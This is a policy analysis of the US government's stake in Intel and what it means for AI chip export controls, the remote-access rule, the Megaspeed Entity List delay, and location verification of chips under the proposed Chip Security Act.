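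Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more hopeful and thought Intel was gaining technical credibility with each customer commitment and each new process. The 18A-P contract and the lower costs since then support this view, making it more likely that Intel's technology is good enough. It is still unclear whether customers will order enough wafers to pay for the next generation.

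### Whether a second supplier makes chips harder to monitor

Some people who want governments to be able to restrain AI see a narrow supply chain as an advantage, whereas the case for Intel so far has assumed that more suppliers are better. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. States would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. That looks practical while so few factories make AI chips.

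Barnett thinks governments could track new chip production considerably more easily than they could find chips already sold, but would struggle to regain the ability to track production once they lost it. The paper therefore recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, it recommends that governments let this equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with a future verification system.

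Intel's success would weaken this kind of concentration only slightly. Inspectors would have a few more factories to visit, in a country that already has leading-edge production and would have to be part of any agreement. Intel also buys its extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, and an accelerator made at Intel would most likely need memory from the same three companies as one made at TSMC, so those bottlenecks would remain. A new leading-edge manufacturer in a country that refused inspections would do much more damage.

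More domestic production clearly helps American regulators, because Congress could require a factory in Arizona to report every wafer of AI chips and admit inspectors without needing Taiwan's cooperation. This is as true of TSMC's factories in Phoenix as of Intel's, since they are under US jurisdiction even though the federal government owns no shares in TSMC. The government's stake in Intel therefore adds to oversight only if it prevents US factories from closing or gets new ones built.

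Rival governments might find it harder to verify limits on AI chips if Intel makes them. Barnett stresses that states will accept long-lasting limits only if they can check that their rivals are complying, but may refuse to let inspectors into sensitive military sites. Intel makes chips for the US military under the Secure Enclave program. If it made AI accelerators in the same buildings, the US might not want Chinese inspectors counting wafers there. A commercial TSMC factory would probably be easier to open to inspectors.

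Relying on Taiwan also puts monitoring at risk. Barnett observes that a war between the US and China would make negotiations over AI almost impossible, and Taiwan is the most likely place for one to start. If Taiwan's factories were lost, Japan, South Korea, Europe and China would also have a strong reason to build their own as fast as possible. The supply chain might then spread across more countries than if the US had supported a second supplier beforehand. This is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that the supply chain that is narrowest today will stay the easiest to monitor.

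## What the stake changes for export controls and chip tracking

Once an AI chip leaves the United States, the government's main power over it is export licensing, which applies to every covered chip regardless of who owns the company that made it. The Intel shares don't expand that legal power, but they make the Commerce Department, which grants the licenses, part owner of a company that sells most of its products abroad.

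### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports of goods under US jurisdiction and later shipments of those goods between or within foreign countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and can change them without asking for public comment. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American software or equipment can need the same license as one made in Arizona.

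The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips to cover mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the October 2022 controls, set the main threshold at 4,800. Intel's GPU D-series performs 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second (1.3 petaflops), so its TPP is about 10,400. Intel therefore needs a license to sell its own accelerator in China, just as Nvidia does.

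The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally presumes that it will deny such a license. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for direct exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of the company's shipments of that product to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

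BIS can also act against particular buyers by putting them on the Entity List, which means nobody may send them controlled US technology without a license. A listing currently covers only the companies it names. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it soon suspended that change, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The chip controls are stricter about ownership, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

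### The rule of November 19

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced accelerators could often rent them from a data center in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

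"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. With current chips, a company reaches that quickly:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Intel GPU D-series | 10,400 | 1,154 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

A Chinese customer could therefore rent one 72-chip rack of Rubins without triggering the rule, but not two. Data centers already providing more than this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

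The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced.

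The part most relevant to Intel's foundry changes what chip manufacturers must find out about their customers. A foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a restricted data center accelerator unless it can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a country that needs a license for AI chips. These duties apply to both TSMC and Intel, and they probably do more to reveal who is having AI chips made than owning 5.5% of one foundry could.

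Export controls do not restrict sales to buyers inside the United States, which is a large gap. The government's stake in Intel does not close it, because the stake gives the government no say over whom Intel sells to.

### A regulator with shares in the company it regulates

In 2024, the last full year before the deal, 76% of Intel's revenue came from outside the United States. China was its largest market, with 29%, or about $15.5 billion. These figures are based on where Intel bills its customers, so they include sales of processors that Asian manufacturers put into computers for American buyers. Even so, if Washington closed the Chinese market to Intel, the government would lose money as a shareholder. At $55 a share, a 5% fall in Intel's stock price would reduce the value of the shares the government holds outside escrow by about $0.8 billion.

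Intel mostly sells ordinary PC and server processors in China, which usually need no license unless the buyer is on the Entity List. Commerce could therefore help Intel by keeping a big Chinese customer off the list, or by licensing sales to one already on it. It could also help by restricting Intel's competitors more tightly, which would be harder to spot because it would look like strict enforcement.

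Before the deal, Commerce was willing to restrict exports even when Intel would lose sales. In May 2024 it revoked licenses that had allowed Intel to sell processors to Huawei, and Intel told investors that its revenue for the quarter would fall below the middle of its forecast. In March 2025 BIS added several subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that uses Intel's processors, to the Entity List. About a month after Commerce received its first Intel shares, BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, a change that could have lost Intel more Chinese customers. BIS suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China, which is enough to explain the suspension without the government's stake in Intel.

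No public evidence shows that the stake has affected a licensing decision, but the law keeps license applications confidential, so an effect could go unnoticed. Intel's D-series is one case to watch. Its performance is low enough for the easier review that BIS introduced in January, but that review covers only chips that were already on sale in the US at the time, which seems to rule out the new card. If Intel started selling it in China anyway, Commerce would need to explain why it allowed the sales.

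The government has a stronger financial interest in some of Nvidia's exports, although this is unrelated to the Intel deal. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licenses. When President Trump decided that December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, he raised the government's share to 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications, so lawyers doubted that the government could simply collect a percentage. In January 2026 the administration instead put a 25% tariff on such chips as they entered the US on their way to China. The chips have to pass through the US because they must be tested in an American laboratory.

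The government collects about 25 cents of every dollar of H200 sales to China. Its Intel shares entitle it to at most 5.5 cents of every dollar of Intel's sales there, even if the whole dollar is profit. The 21% federal corporate tax on profits already gives the government a larger interest than this in every American chip company's success. Nvidia's payments also depend directly on the Commerce Department approving exports, while Intel's share price depends on many other things.

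The political incentive may be larger than the financial one. Trump has boasted about what the Intel shares are worth, and an official who caused a sharp fall in the price might be blamed for it. Moving the shares to a department that does not license exports would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would do little to reduce pressure from the White House.

### Seventeen months to list Megaspeed

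Commerce can be slow to act even when its Intel shares are not involved. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, was suspected of passing them on to unauthorized users. According to a joint statement by the Justice Department and Commerce on November 17 (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

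BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about seventeen months after the inspection. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on CNBC about the delay. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), he said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing for months, but that Commerce was in charge.

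In the joint statement, Commerce replied that it had found the suspicious activity itself and had a strong record against smugglers. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. None of this explains why the listing took so long. The departments did not say they had waited to avoid alerting a suspect, as prosecutors sometimes want regulators to do, and Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents visited it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the case.

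Megaspeed is now on the US Entity List, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules needs a license, which BIS will presumptively deny. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS legally based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no criminal charges against it have been reported. Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company, so the listing mostly affects resellers and server makers.

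Nothing connects the delay to Intel, but the delay makes it harder to trust Commerce with a conflict of interest, because an outsider could not easily tell a favor to Intel from the department's ordinary slowness. Other departments can sometimes step in. BIS announced the November 19 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency's press release (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

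### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors found out about Megaspeed's chips by asking for records and visiting. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad.

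Despite its name, the mechanism can be outside the chip. Commerce could choose periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, attestations of where the chips are, or location signals from the chips, and any one of these could be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could borrow chips for the day or move incriminating equipment off-site. That seems right, although Commerce could order surprise visits under the same wording.

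Location verification, which means checking where a chip is, can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. (Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fiber, so a cautious inspector might allow 1,500 kilometers.)

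Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in either place. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove little, since the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometers away. A slow reply proves little anywhere, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem closer, he would have to extract its secret key and put it in another device near the server, so protecting the key matters more than the accuracy of the clock.

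Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. Accelerators in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would pass every location check, so the remote access rule relies on data centers knowing their customers.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 that putting kill switches and backdoors in chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. This is a good argument against remote shutdown, but a much weaker one against signing a random number. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster is not neutral, but Nvidia's own products support his account. In December 2025 the company said it had developed optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including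 where they are.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill. Negotiators have been discussing the Chip Security Act as part of that bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act passes this month with the committee's deadline, location checks might not become mandatory until the end of 2027.

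### What Intel could contribute

Nobody appears to have formally proposed using the Intel stake to put tracking or other governance features into chips. The Purchase Agreement does not provide for it, and the Chip Security Act would apply to covered chips from any company. The possibilities below are inferences from what Intel makes.

Intel could most easily add tracking features to chips it designs itself. Its recent Xeon processors can already prove to a distant computer which software is running in a protected part of the machine. Intel might extend this so that a server could also sign replies to location checks. But the checks would cover only the processor, and a smuggler could move the accelerators beside it to a server with AMD processors. Intel could put the feature directly into its D-series accelerators, but those are not the chips smugglers want most.

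Intel would also have a commercial reason to refuse, because some customers would buy from AMD instead if only Intel's chips had trackers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having built. The regulators would presumably be even more suspicious of a tracker from a company that the US government partly owns.

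As a manufacturer, Intel could give each chip a permanent identity and record where it was first shipped. Its packaging business would be particularly well suited to this, even when the dies come from other foundries, and the records could feed an international chip registry. Intel would need its customers' consent to share the records with the government, unless a law required every packaging company to share them.

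Intel could not simply add a tracker to a customer's chip, because the customer supplies the finished layout, writes the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), and normally holds the keys needed to authorize updates. A foundry that secretly changed the design would break its contract and could ruin the chip. It would also be doing what the US military fears foreign factories will do, and few designers would trust it with another order.

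The government already pays Intel to make chips under close supervision through the Secure Enclave program, which might be the best place to try a new security chip. The military could order a small one that stores keys and resists tampering. If it worked, other companies could build the design into their accelerators. The government would be acting as a customer, so it could place the same order without owning Intel shares.

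The shares might make Intel more willing to agree to a request from Lutnick, but they give him no right to insist. Commerce has a more direct way to get location checks on the chips that matter most, because BIS can attach conditions to export licenses. It could require the checks of Nvidia now, without waiting for Congress.
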